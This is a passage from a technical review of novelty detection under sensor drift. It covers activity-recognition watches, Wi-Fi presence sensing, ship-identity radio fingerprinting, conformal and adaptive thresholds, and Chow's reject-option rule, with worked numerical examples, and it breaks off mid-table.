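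The test included no unseen activities, and Cotti and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't identify which physical factor changed. They did not test how well the system recognises activities after a change, leaving that for future work, so the results don't show how many flagged windows had wrong labels.

### Why both tails matter

The score covers both tails because changed conditions can also make a network unusually confident. Covering both makes the score somewhat less sensitive to rises in uncertainty but allows it to detect falls. Suppose uncertainty on familiar data follows N(0,1). A one-sided detector flags only high uncertainty, a two-sided detector flags both extremes, and each has a 5% false-alarm rate. If a change raises the mean by 2, the one-sided detector catches 64% of windows and the two-sided one catches 52%. If the change lowers the mean by 2, the one-sided detector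 catches about 0.01%, while the two-sided one still catches 52%.

The softmax result of 0.327 for receiver c shows that uncertainty doesn't reliably rise when conditions change. Because the score is two-sided, a value below 0.5 means that softmax uncertainty tended to be more typical of the training data in windows from the moved receiver than in held-out windows from the original receiver. The result is therefore not direct evidence of overconfidence.

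For example, if the held-out windows were spread evenly over the training range, changed windows spread evenly between the 17th and 83rd percentiles could produce an AUROC of 0.327. A 5% threshold would flag none of these changed windows in either tail. Checking both tails is therefore sensible but not always enough. Cotti and colleagues give no results for a one-sided score, so how much the second tail helps in Wi-HAR is unknown.

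### Full-spectrum detection

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) proposed a test that requires a system to accept known classes under changed conditions while rejecting new classes. They argue that leaving drifted inputs out of testing, or treating them as unknown, contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark covering 40 methods, has a full-spectrum version that differs from the standard one only by adding three kinds of changed images to the known classes: artistic renderings, newly collected photographs, and photographs with blur, noise or other corruptions. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 known classes, most methods' AUROC was more than ten percentage points lower in the full-spectrum version when the unknown classes looked similar to the known ones. The AUROC of softmax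 confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662, was for MOS, a method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy.

Newer methods have the same problem. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) compares ten scores on two networks. On one network, the energy score's average AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.675. The paper's own method, which checks whether the objects in an image usually appear together, performed best on both networks, but its AUROC still fell from 0.878 to 0.774 on the stronger network.

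These figures pool changed and unchanged known images, so they understate the effect of the change. If half of the known images were changed, the energy score's AUROC on the changed images alone would be only 0.53.

Some of these flags may be useful, because the network mislabels many of the changed images and an operator might want those rejected. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, adding the changed images lowered classification accuracy from 76.2% to 54.4%. But the problem isn't limited to images the network mislabels. In a separate analysis of changed images that the network labels correctly, *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that none of seven detectors could reject a large share of new classes without also rejecting a large share of these images.

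Training on altered copies of the known images helps some scores. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, one such method, AugMix, raised the full-spectrum AUROC of SHE, a score based on stored training features, from 0.612 to 0.697. This was the paper's best result for similar-looking unknowns. But SHE without AugMix came last of ten on both networks in the object co-occurrence study, so the choice of score may not carry over to another network. A watch developer could train on recordings with swapped or reversed axes, but this would help only with changes the developer had foreseen.

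Yang, Zhou and Liu tried to remove the effect of conditions from the score. Their method measures how unusual an image's content and style are together and how unusual its style is alone, then combines the two so that style cancels out. For a watch, walking with it on the wrong wrist might score 6 overall and 5 for style, leaving 1, while rowing with it on the usual wrist might score 6 and 1, leaving 5. The method requires a measure of style that contains no information about the class. Such a measure may not exist for motion data, because a loose strap changes the strength of the signal, which also distinguishes running from walking.

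### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. If all of a wearer's cycling windows lay in one region of the feature space last year, and 30% of the windows that look roughly like cycling lie in a new region beside it this year, the wearer may have started rowing or may have bought a second bicycle with a different riding position. Both explanations can produce identical unlabelled data, so no algorithm could choose between them from that data alone, however many windows it received.

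A similar ambiguity exists even when the known classes haven't drifted. Suppose 80% of windows look like standing and 20% don't look like anything in the training data. The wearer may be standing 80% of the time, or may be standing 60% of the time and doing something new for the other 40%, if half of the new activity looks like standing, as an elevator ride might. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) states the general result that neither the frequency of a new class nor the distribution of its data can be determined without further assumptions.

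*Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) gives conditions that remove this ambiguity. One is that the new activity never enters some region of the data. If 25% of all standing windows used to fall in that region, and 15% of the new windows do, the wearer is standing for 60% of the time. The calculation fails if standing itself has drifted, because the share of standing windows in that region may no longer be 25%. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the earlier conditions are not sufficient when new classes appear while the known ones are also changing.

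*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related limit for systems that output a short list of possible labels. Unlabelled data can't guarantee that useful lists will contain the correct label often enough for every class, unless we assume something about how inputs relate to labels after a shift.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) replaces the single score with several statistics to characterise the type of shift. This can help when blur and a new object affect the statistics differently, but two causes that produce identical inputs also produce identical statistics. The remaining approaches therefore use information from outside the input or make an assumption about how drift behaves.

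### A reference signal

If nobody is in a room, a change in its Wi-Fi signal can't come from a new activity. Khamaisi, Sigg and Rodrigues (2026), in *OpenCSI*, use this fact to keep a presence detector calibrated. They placed eight cheap Wi-Fi chips around a room, which gives 56 one-way links. While the room is empty, the system learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each link's signal strength A. Afterwards it computes

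z = |A − μ| / σ.

For example, a link might have μ = 10 and σ = 0.2 when the room is empty. When somebody walks in, the signal rises to 10.8 and z rises to 4. If a moved cupboard instead raises the empty-room signal to 11, z stays at 5 and the system reports an occupied room all day. Measuring the empty room again sets μ to 11 and brings z back to 0.

Khamaisi and colleagues tested this by running the system in a robotics laboratory with the empty-room reference from a living room. The F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections of people, fell from 0.98 to 0.25, and the system recognised only 0.5% of empty periods as empty. Thirty seconds of fresh empty-room data brought F1 back to 0.98. An outdated reference can therefore account for nearly all of a large loss in performance, and such a loss is quick to repair.

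The method depends on knowing when the room is empty. The system treats the room as empty for its first two minutes, so anyone present then becomes part of the reference. Later it looks for periods when the signal is steady. Khamaisi and colleagues warn that slow movements of large objects, such as a door or furniture, can become part of the reference, and that factories and server rooms may have no quiet periods. The system might also mistake a room with a person lying still for an empty one.

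A reference also reveals only the drift that affects it. An empty room looks the same whoever lives there, so it can't show that a new resident walks differently. Clean air can show that a gas sensor's resting level has moved, but not necessarily that the sensor has become less sensitive to one odour. *OpenCSI* detects only whether someone is present. Dividing by σ removes information about the size of a disturbance, which the system would need to tell moving people from still ones across different rooms.

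### Shared shifts and new clusters

Even without a reference signal, a system can look for signs that distinguish drift from a new event. Moving a watch to the other wrist changes the data for every activity, while taking up rowing adds a new group of windows and leaves the other groups unchanged.

Some older algorithms examine one new cluster at a time. *DenDrift* (2021) describes how MINAS measures the distance from a new cluster to the nearest known one and treats a short distance as drift and a long one as novelty. Suppose the known clusters, measured on a single feature, are sitting at 0, walking at 4 and cycling at 8, and the limit for drift is a distance of 2. If an ageing sensor adds 3 to every reading, the clusters move to 3, 7 and 11. The rule then mistakes sitting for drifted walking, walking for drifted cycling, and cycling for a new activity. A rule that compared all three clusters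 together could find that a single shift of 3 explains all the changes.

Lee and colleagues' method, DART, tracks a shared shift in images by keeping one moving centre for known inputs and another for unknown ones. It uses softmax confidence to split the first batch of images into two groups and averages the features of each group. Each later image gets a novelty score, which is its distance from the known centre divided by the sum of its distances from both centres. An image 2 units from the known centre and 6 from the unknown one scores 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. The method then splits the new batch by score, discards outliers and moves each centre towards its group's new average. It also checks regularly whether the two centres have swapped.

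DART had an average AUROC of 0.89 on ImageNet images with severe corruptions applied to both known and unknown classes, compared with 0.80 for the next best method. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.81 on clean images to 0.26 on corrupted ones, and that of nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.76 to 0.38. This is strong evidence, at least for images, that known and unknown inputs can remain separable even when drift makes fixed references misleading.

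DART assumes that unknown inputs form a group of their own, and its AUROC fell to 0.68 when Lee and colleagues mixed unknown images from five sources. Half of every batch was unknown in the main tests, though they report that the method still works with 1% unknown images if the centres start in the right places. But a watch may go days without recording any unknown activity. The method would still split each batch in two, and the "unknown" centre could settle on a known activity such as cycling.

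Komorniczak (2026), in *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition*, uses two copies of one autoencoder. The copy that detects drift retrains whenever reconstruction errors rise, while the copy that detects new classes stays fixed until someone confirms a new class. This prevents the novelty detector from learning new classes before anyone confirms them, but drifted inputs from known classes may keep being flagged as new.

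The experiments don't test that risk, because the streams used to measure novelty detection contained no drift. In the streams used to measure drift detection, the arrival of a new class counted as drift. This follows a common definition, also used in *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), that treats a new class as a special case of drift. A drift alarm under this definition doesn't distinguish a new class from a familiar one that has drifted. All the data were synthetic, and all the drifts were sudden.

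A new event is harder to tell from drift when it appears gradually. Suppose a company gives its staff walking poles, and over ten months everyone switches from ordinary walking, centred at 4, to walking with poles, centred at the nearby value of 5.5. A system that updates its walking centre every month sees it move by about 0.15 each time, which looks like slow sensor drift. After ten months, the system labels walking with poles as ordinary walking.

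These data fit the usual description of gradual drift, which *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines as a transition in which an old and a new pattern coexist and the new one becomes steadily more common. Waiting for a separate cluster doesn't help, because cluster-based detectors fail when a change doesn't create one (*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, 2017). Assuming that new events are rare doesn't help either, because some new patterns become dominant after they appear (*Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal*, 2022).

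The system can also mistake a familiar activity for a new one. For example, a knee injury may change how someone runs without affecting how they sit or cycle. Only the running windows then shift, and if they shift far enough, the system will treat running as a new activity.

### Agreement between sensors

When someone wears a watch and carries a phone, both devices record the same movement. If both record something unfamiliar, a new activity is the more likely explanation, but if only the watch does, its strap may be loose. *OpenCSI* offers a basic form of this comparison by giving each of its 56 links a reliability score, so an operator can see which have degraded. The score combines the age of the link's reference, the number of quiet samples behind it, signal quality and the rate of incoming data. But none of these directly compares the present signal with the reference, so a link could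 have a recent, well-supported reference that is wrong.

Drift can change the readings of several sensors at once if they share its cause. The four antennas in Wi-HAR belong to one receiver, so moving it changes what all four record. A heatwave could affect every gas sensor in an electronic nose. A new event can also change the readings of only some sensors. During an elevator ride, an air-pressure sensor records a clear change, while an accelerometer records almost the same data as for standing. A rule that attributes a change in just one sensor to drift would therefore miss the ride.

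To use agreement between sensors well, developers need to know which events each sensor can detect and which disturbances affect the sensors together. Wi-HAR's results for different receivers don't show this because its network never trained on data from receivers b and c. A better test would train a separate detector for each receiver, then introduce unseen activities and changed conditions in turn.

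### A few labels

A system can address this question directly by asking the wearer, "What were you doing just now?" *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) selects a few informative unlabelled inputs for a person to label, then uses the labels to classify drifted inputs from known classes and reject inputs from new classes. The paper reports improvements in both tasks.

Labeling a few flagged windows works well when they all have the same cause, but badly when a rare new event is hidden among many drifted ones. Suppose the watch has moved to the other wrist and flags 1,000 windows, of which 990 are walking and ten are rowing. A random sample of twenty would contain no rowing about 82% of the time, and the developers would conclude that the whole problem was drift. Even if rowing made up 10% of the flagged windows, the sample would contain none 12% of the time. Labeling the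 most unusual windows might help, but if drift has made walking look stranger than rowing, the windows chosen will be walking.

The answers also depend on what people consider the same activity. An employee who has started using walking poles may truthfully answer "walking", and the system will then label the new movement as walking. That label is correct for a step counter but wrong for a study of how poles affect the shoulders, so the developers have to decide which distinction matters before they ask. The timing of the question also matters, because few people can identify an activity from an acceleration trace a week later, and nobody can identify a gas by smell after it has dispersed.

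## Why can the threshold fail while AUROC stays high, and how is it reset?

If drift raises every novelty score by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but a fixed threshold becomes too low. An operator can often reset the threshold using recent data from known classes, which are easier to get than examples of unknown events. This fails if those data contain events that the system should detect.

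### The same AUROC with five times the false alarms

In the earlier bell-curve example, known scores follow N(0,1) and unknown scores follow N(2,1). Suppose an ageing sensor adds 1 to both.

| | Before drift | After drift, old threshold | After drift, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1.645 | 1.645 | 2.645 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 26% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 64% | 91% | 64% |
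| False alarms per hour of familiar activity | 36 | 187 | 36 |

The detector has not improved, although its detection rate has risen to 91%. Lowering the threshold to 0.645 before the drift would have given the same two rates.

If every score falls by 1 instead, the old threshold gives a 0.4% false alarm rate but detects only 26% of unknown events. This failure is harder to notice because the watch raises fewer alarms.

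*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which deals with laser-based detection of cars, lists four changes that can make a threshold from one condition fail in another. Three of them are that the scores separate right from wrong detections less well, that wrong detections become more common, and that all the scores shift. Of these three, only weaker separation lowers AUROC. A new threshold compensates for shifted scores, but if separation is weaker or wrong detections are more common, it has to withhold more correct detections to stay within the same error limit.

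An operator who sees more alarms therefore needs to know whether the ranking has also got worse. The operator can measure the false-alarm rate using only labelled known events, but needs labelled unknown events as well to measure AUROC again.

### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Split conformal prediction gives an exact version of the rule that sets the threshold near the 95th percentile of the calibration scores. It ranks the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and, for a target false-alarm rate α, sets the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 scores and a 5% target, the threshold is the 95th score.

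This works because the score of a new known-class input exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five when added to the 99 calibration scores. If all orders of the 100 scores are equally likely, the new score has a 1% chance of holding each rank, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, write the same rule as a p-value:

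p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1).

The system flags the input if p ≤ α. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% target requires at least 19 calibration inputs and a 1% target requires at least 99.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets that developers might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the p-values of different new inputs depend on one another because they share one calibration set. If that set's scores happen to be low, every later known input is more likely to cause a false alarm. With 99 independent calibration scores, the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Bates and colleagues also derive a confidence bound on the false-alarm rate that holds for all thresholds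 at once.

The guarantee covers false alarms only. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it while detecting nothing.

Exchangeability is the assumption that all orders of the scores are equally likely. Drift breaks it because, if later scores tend to be higher, the newest score is more likely to rank near the top. In the table above, the newest score has a 26% chance of exceeding the old threshold.

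Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, use a weighted version that relies less on calibration scores from different conditions. If calibration score i has a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, then

false-alarm rate ≤ α + Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score swapped places with score i. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is zero. Under drift, lower weights for old scores reduce the extra term, but they also shrink the effective calibration set. If each score gets 0.9 times the weight of the next newer one, the weights add up to at most 10. The smallest p-value is then 1/11, or 9%, so the system can never raise an alarm at a 5% target.

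The dᵢ are unknown in practice, so Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights that spread the p-values of recent inputs as evenly as possible between 0 and 1. This assumes that those inputs were mostly normal.

### Fifty ship messages instead of one

Abdul Razak and colleagues measured how a threshold failed under real drift. A single receiver beside the Istanbul Strait recorded ships' identity broadcasts over 13 days in September 2026. The researchers trained five networks on the first session to recognise 35 ships, then tested the networks on traffic recorded at least ten days later. In that traffic, 33 known ships and 31 unknown ones sent enough messages to be included.

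A ship under way reports every two to ten seconds, so the receiver can combine evidence from many messages that claim the same identity:

1. The network turns a message into features. The novelty score is the sum of the distances to the ten nearest training messages.
2. The system converts this score into a tail probability p, the share of calibration messages with a higher score.
3. It adds log(0.095/p) to a running total and sets the total back to zero if it would become negative. Statisticians call this a cumulative-sum test.
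4. It raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold within 50 messages.

A typical message from a known ship (p = 0.5) lowers the total by 1.66, while an unusual one (p = 0.01) raises it by 2.25. The 5,825 calibration messages set a floor of 1/5,825 on p, so one message can add at most 6.3. The average alarm threshold after resetting was 36.6. At that threshold, an alarm needs at least six messages, so a single burst of interference can't trigger it.

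After ten days or more, this procedure had an AUROC of 0.956 (95% interval 0.913 to 0.989, from resampling ships). Every ship counted equally, however often it transmitted. The best single-message score, the nearest-neighbour distance, reached 0.899, compared with 0.843 for softmax confidence and 0.810 for energy. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, combining messages raised the detection rate from 66% to 85%.

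Waiting for more messages stopped helping at about 50, with AUROC at 0.931 for five messages, 0.956 for 50 and 0.954 for 100. Accumulating messages also can't make up for poor features. The same procedure reached an AUROC of at most 0.849 with features from a published ship-identification network, which Abdul Razak and colleagues rebuilt and retrained.

Tighter clusters did not help either, although they had improved the Wi-Fi fingerprinting system described earlier. Four training methods that pull together messages from the same ship lowered AUROC by 0.019 to 0.051, and three of these drops remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Abdul Razak and colleagues suggest that tight clusters draw an unknown ship's drifted messages towards those of known ships.

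The messages contain position and course, so the network might have learned where each ship was sailing instead of how its transmitter behaves. To check this, the researchers retrained it on a short segment without identity, position or motion. AUROC was 0.873, compared with 0.891 for an equally short segment with position and course, so message content made little difference.

Some failures still don't show in the average. Four of the 31 unknown ships had individual AUROCs below 0.9, and the lowest was 0.58, so a shore station would distinguish that ship from known ships little better than chance.

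### What ten days did to the ranking

Abdul Razak and colleagues also compared different gaps between training and testing:

| Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random split of one session | 0.986 |
| At least half an hour | 0.962 |
| About five days | 0.935 |
| At least ten days | 0.956 |

The rows do not form a decay curve because the ships, and some of the networks, differ between them. Only nine known ships returned with enough traffic for the five-day test, which may explain why its result was lower than the ten-day test's. The first row is too favourable because 91% of the test messages arrived within a minute of a training message from the same ship.

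A fairer comparison uses the same networks for both dates. The networks in the ten-day test had an AUROC of 0.967 on their own first-session test data, so their AUROC fell by only 0.011, and the drop was not consistent across the five networks. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the first-session data came from a random split and included fewer ships.

### Resetting the ship threshold

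The threshold fared much worse than the ranking. One chosen to give 5% false alarms in the first session gave 20.9% after ten days.

If a known ship's new messages are exchangeable with the calibration messages, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and −log p averages 1. Each message should then change the ship's running total by log 0.095 + 1, or −1.35, on average. The measured average was also −1.35 on the random split, but it was −0.74 after ten days. The totals of known ships still tended to fall, but only about half as fast, so chance runs of unusual messages reached the threshold more often.

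An operator can calculate this average from known ships alone. A rise can warn that the threshold is out of date, but it could also mean that unknown ships have been mistaken for known ones.

Theoretical guarantees can be far off in these conditions. If scores are independent and exchangeable, a threshold of 11.4 guarantees an average of at least 21,000 messages between false alarms, but Abdul Razak and colleagues measured about 108. Drift may not explain the whole gap, since successive messages from one ship are also correlated.

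The reset used the earliest quarter of the known ships' messages in the new period, which arrived within the first 4.7 of its 30.1 hours. The new threshold was the lowest at which no more than 5% of the 50-message runs from known ships caused an alarm. On the remaining traffic, it gave 5.3% false alarms and detected 88.8% of runs from unknown ships. The false-alarm rate varied from 3.0% to 9.2% across the five networks.

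Using only the earliest tenth of the messages gave a stricter threshold, with 2.2% false alarms and 71.4% detection. Using half gave 6.4% false alarms and 88.8% detection, which was no better than using a quarter.

This is good evidence that a reset can repair a threshold without any examples of unknown ships, but weaker evidence about how long the repair lasts, because the test covered only about the next 25 hours at one site with one receiver. The number of false alarms also remains considerable. Fifty messages take two to eight minutes, so a rate of 5.3% means roughly 0.4 to 1.6 false alarms per hour for each known ship under way.

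### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Instead of waiting for an operator, a system can adjust its threshold after every input. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets, which are ranges of values meant to contain the true outcome with a chosen probability. Their method replaces the fixed error target α with a working value that changes over time:

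αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the last range missed the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next range. For a novelty detector, a false alarm would count as a miss and raise the threshold.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run error rate approaches α for any sequence of data, however it drifts. After T inputs, the average error rate differs from α by at most

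(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With α and α₁ at 0.05 and γ at 0.005, the bound is 0.19 after 1,000 inputs, too loose to be useful, and 0.02 after 10,000. It also limits only the average, so periods with too many errors can offset periods with too few. With a larger γ, the threshold adapts faster but is less stable. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), a follow-up, gives a method that adapts to changes in the size of the drift without needing that size in advance.

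A sensing system has difficulty obtaining errₜ because it depends on the true label. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock-market volatility, where the true value soon becomes available, but a watch receives no label showing whether the last window it flagged was rowing. To control the false-alarm rate this way, the system would have to update only on inputs that someone has confirmed as belonging to known classes.

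A tempting shortcut is to count every alarm as false. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a threshold q that follows the rule

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α),

where eₜ is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each quiet input lowers it by 0.005. The alarm rate therefore returns to 10% even if something has gone wrong.

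Suppose a microphone monitors a machine and a bearing cracks, permanently raising the scores by 2. Atarmla proves that the crack causes about 2/η, or 40, extra alarms in total, however long the crack lasts. The alarm rate then returns to its target, although the bearing is still cracked.

Slow faults are even harder to notice. If wear raises the scores by 0.001 per sound clip, the alarm rate settles at α + 0.001/η, or 12%. It is still 12% after 8,000 clips, when the scores have risen by eight standard deviations. In Atarmla's simulation, a sudden fault of four standard deviations raised the alarm rate to 26%, while a gradual fault of eight standard deviations never raised it above 14%. A steady alarm rate from such a system is therefore not evidence that no fault has occurred.

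Part of this limit applies to every method. If a monitor has to tolerate any drift of up to v per step, it can't be relied on to detect a fault that grows by 2v per step. The sensor might also be drifting downwards by v, and the combined rise of v would look like permitted drift. This is a worst case, and a monitor could do better if engineers knew which way the sensor was likely to drift. Because a real change can look like permitted drift, a system that follows slow changes could also learn walking with poles as ordinary walking.

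### Labels from people

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use experts' labels to adjust the threshold of a deployed system. Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025), in *ASAT*, extend this method by also retraining the novelty score. Both methods limit the miss rate, which the papers call the false positive rate, whereas a threshold set on known data alone does not control it. In one image benchmark that Yamada and colleagues cite, thresholds that kept 95% of known images missed between 32% and 91% of unknown ones.

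In ASAT, a person labels every flagged input and a random share of the accepted ones. Suppose that share is 10%, and the person finds 40 unknown inputs among the flagged ones and two in the sample. Each of those two counts as ten, so the estimated miss rate is 20 out of 60, or 33%. The system then sets the threshold to accept as many known inputs as possible while keeping this estimate, plus a safety margin, below the limit.

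The sample of accepted inputs is essential. If people checked only the alarms, the system would never learn about the events it had missed.

ASAT is less suitable for a drifting sensor with rare events. It uses a fixed set collected before deployment to estimate how many known inputs it will accept, so the estimate goes out of date when the known classes drift. Its guarantee also assumes stable conditions, so the miss rate can exceed the limit for a while after a change.

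The method also flags every input at first, and its theorem requires about 760 confirmed unknown inputs before the guarantee applies at 95% confidence. If 50 of every 10,000 windows are unknown, someone would have to label about 150,000 windows, or more than 200 hours of watch data, to find that many.

### One threshold for two conditions

Resetting a single threshold is not enough when old and new conditions occur side by side. In the DCASE machine-sound task, normal clips from the source and target conditions can have very different scores, but the same threshold must be used for both. In *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration*, Mkrtchian (2026) puts the scores on a common scale by replacing each raw score with its approximate percentile among normal training clips from the same condition.

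The system estimates which condition a test clip comes from by its distance to the training clips. Ten target clips are too few for reliable percentiles, so Mkrtchian mixes each condition's own percentile with the percentile among all training clips:

calibrated score = (n × own percentile + m × pooled percentile) / (n + m),

where n is the number of training clips from that condition and m sets the strength of the pooling. Suppose a target clip is at the 60th percentile for its own condition and the 98th overall. With m = 0, it scores 0.60. With m = 30 and n = 10, it scores 0.885. Unlike a threshold reset, this can change the order of clips from different conditions and therefore AUROC.

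At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, full calibration (m = 0) reduced the average gap between the two conditions' false-alarm rates from 31 to 16 percentage points, but the actual false-alarm rate was still about 21%. Individual machines also had large errors that don't show up in the averages. For a toy car, calibration raised target AUROC from 0.59 to 0.85 but lowered source AUROC from 0.76 to 0.35.

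Mkrtchian also proposed a way to choose among calibration settings without any recordings of faults. It holds back some normal clips from each condition and prefers the setting that gives both groups the most similar scores. On the 2025 competition data this worked well. Repeating the analysis on earlier years gave less clear results. The table shows the official score, which combines AUROCs from both conditions, for one of the audio networks tested:

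| Year | No calibration | Full calibration | Setting chosen by the similarity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57.95 | 63.68 | 63.52 |
| 2024 | 57.64 | 57.69 | 56.29 |
| 2025 | 55.83 | 59.34 | 61.05 |

Full calibration helped in 2023 and 2025 but made almost no difference in 2024. The similarity check beat it only in 2025, and in all three years the difference between the two was within the variation between machines. The check's ranking of settings correlated with the final scores at 0.54 in 2023, −0.10 in 2024 and 0.81 in 2025. Only the 2025 value remained clearly above zero after Mkrtchian accounted for many settings being variants of one another.

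Similar scores in both conditions also don't mean that a system can detect faults. Using the check alone led to a nearly useless scoring method in both 2023 and 2024, with official scores below 48. Mkrtchian saw such a failure and added a safeguard, used for the figures in the table, that excludes the tenth of settings that perform worst on labelled development data. For a new machine, full calibration is a more defensible default than the selection procedure, although the effect of calibration on the toy car shows that it needs checking too. In July 2026 Mkrtchian fixed a setting for that year's competition before the labels needed to score it were available, so that test will be fairer.

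### When the refresh data are not genuine

A reset treats recent data as normal. If some of that data comes from unknown events, the threshold usually rises and the system misses more events of the same kind. In the bell-curve example without drift, a clean refresh set gives 5% false alarms and 64% detection. If 5% of the refresh data is unknown, the new threshold is 1.95, which gives 2.5% false alarms and 52% detection. If 20% is unknown, false alarms fall to 0.3% and detection falls to 24%. An operator who watches only false alarms would think the system had improved.

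Bashari and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs. They aimed for 1% false alarms with a calibration set in which 5% of the images were outliers, and compared several ways of cleaning it. The averages cover six types of outlier:

| Treatment of the calibration set | False-alarm rate | Detection rate relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Remove every outlier (ideal) | 0.9% | 2.0 |
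| Delete the 5% of images with the highest scores | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Check the 50 highest-scoring images and remove the outliers | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Check 50 random images and keep only the normal ones | 0% | 0 |

Automatic deletion detects more outliers only because it also removes unusual normal images, which makes the threshold too low. The small checked sample detects no outliers because it has at most 50 images, too few for any p-value to be as low as 1%. Checking the most suspicious inputs by hand recovers most of the lost detection with little work.

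Unknown events in the calibration set lower false alarms only if they usually score higher than the known ones. In the Hi-OSCAR tests, running scored as more familiar than the known activities. If running went unnoticed in the calibration set of such a system, it would probably lower the threshold and cause more false alarms.

In a security system, an attacker may also have a reason to contaminate the refresh data. Abdul Razak and colleagues selected their refresh data by the claimed identity in each message. Messages from an intruder already using a known ship's identity would therefore count as genuine and raise the threshold. Their refresh data contained no known attacks, so the study does not show how much this would reduce detection. They recommend refreshing the threshold with data from ships whose identities have been confirmed by other means, or comparing the thresholds from successive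 refreshes.

Even a perfectly clean refresh doesn't help detect a known ship using another's identity, because the open-set test doesn't check the claimed identity. Its AUROC for these cases was exactly 0.500.

Comparing the messages only with training data from the claimed ship raised AUROC to 0.991. With a refreshed threshold, this identity check detected 98.4% of the impersonations at a false-alarm rate of 4.9%. It detected only 58% of the hardest cases, in which unknown ships claimed the identity of the known ship they most resembled. The open-set test was stronger here, detecting 88.8% of unknown ships whatever identity they claimed.

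Abdul Razak and colleagues therefore recommend running both tests, although they did not evaluate the combination. An alarm from either test would count, so the combined false-alarm rate could reach about 10% unless the operator made both thresholds stricter.

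## When should the system abstain, and what should happen next?

A system should withhold its label when giving one would, on average, lead to a worse outcome than passing the input to a fallback such as a person or a further measurement. The input may be an unknown event or a familiar one that the classifier would probably get wrong. AUROC measures only how well a detector catches unknown events, so the detector with the highest AUROC doesn't always lead to the best decisions.

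### Ambiguous and novel inputs

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous input, such as a window in which a runner slows to a walk, lies where known classes overlap or where the model is too simple to separate them. A novel input is very different from the training data, perhaps because the wearer is rowing, the sensor is broken or the data have drifted.

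Labelled examples of rowing would make it a known class. But more examples won't separate standing from riding an elevator in accelerometer data, so the system needs another kind of measurement to tell them apart.

The survey also compares places to put the check. A separate rejector examines the input before the classifier runs. Developers can add it to an existing device, and it saves computation because the classifier doesn't run on rejected inputs. But this rejector can't use the classifier's output, so it typically catches only novel inputs. Catching ambiguous ones requires information from the classifier, such as its class probabilities.

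### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c. If the most likely class has probability p, a label costs 1 − p on average, so the system should answer only if

p ≥ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the reject option to C.-K. Chow's 1957 work, and Chow's 1970 paper set out the version with costs.

With c = 0.2, the system answers when p is at least 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, this requires only determining which side of the threshold the probability is on, not its exact value, since the decision is the same at 0.88 and 0.96. An overconfident network often gets the side wrong. Temperature scaling, which did little to help rank unknown events, can help here because it corrects the average confidence on known classes.

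The value of c should include the fallback's own mistakes. If asking a technician takes time worth 0.05 and the technician is wrong 5% of the time, c is 0.10. The system should then label a window with p = 0.95, because the average loss from labeling it is 0.05, which is less than c.

### Adding the chance of an unknown event

The 0.95 assumes that the window belongs to a known class. Let q be the probability that it doesn't, and let L be the cost of giving an unknown event a known label. The system should abstain if

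(1 − q)(1 − p) + qL > c.

With p = 0.95, c = 0.1 and L = 5, this means abstaining once q exceeds about 1%. With L = 1, the limit is about 5%. It also depends on how sure the classifier is about the known classes:

| Top class probability, if the input is known | Limit on q when L = 1 | Limit on q when L = 5 |
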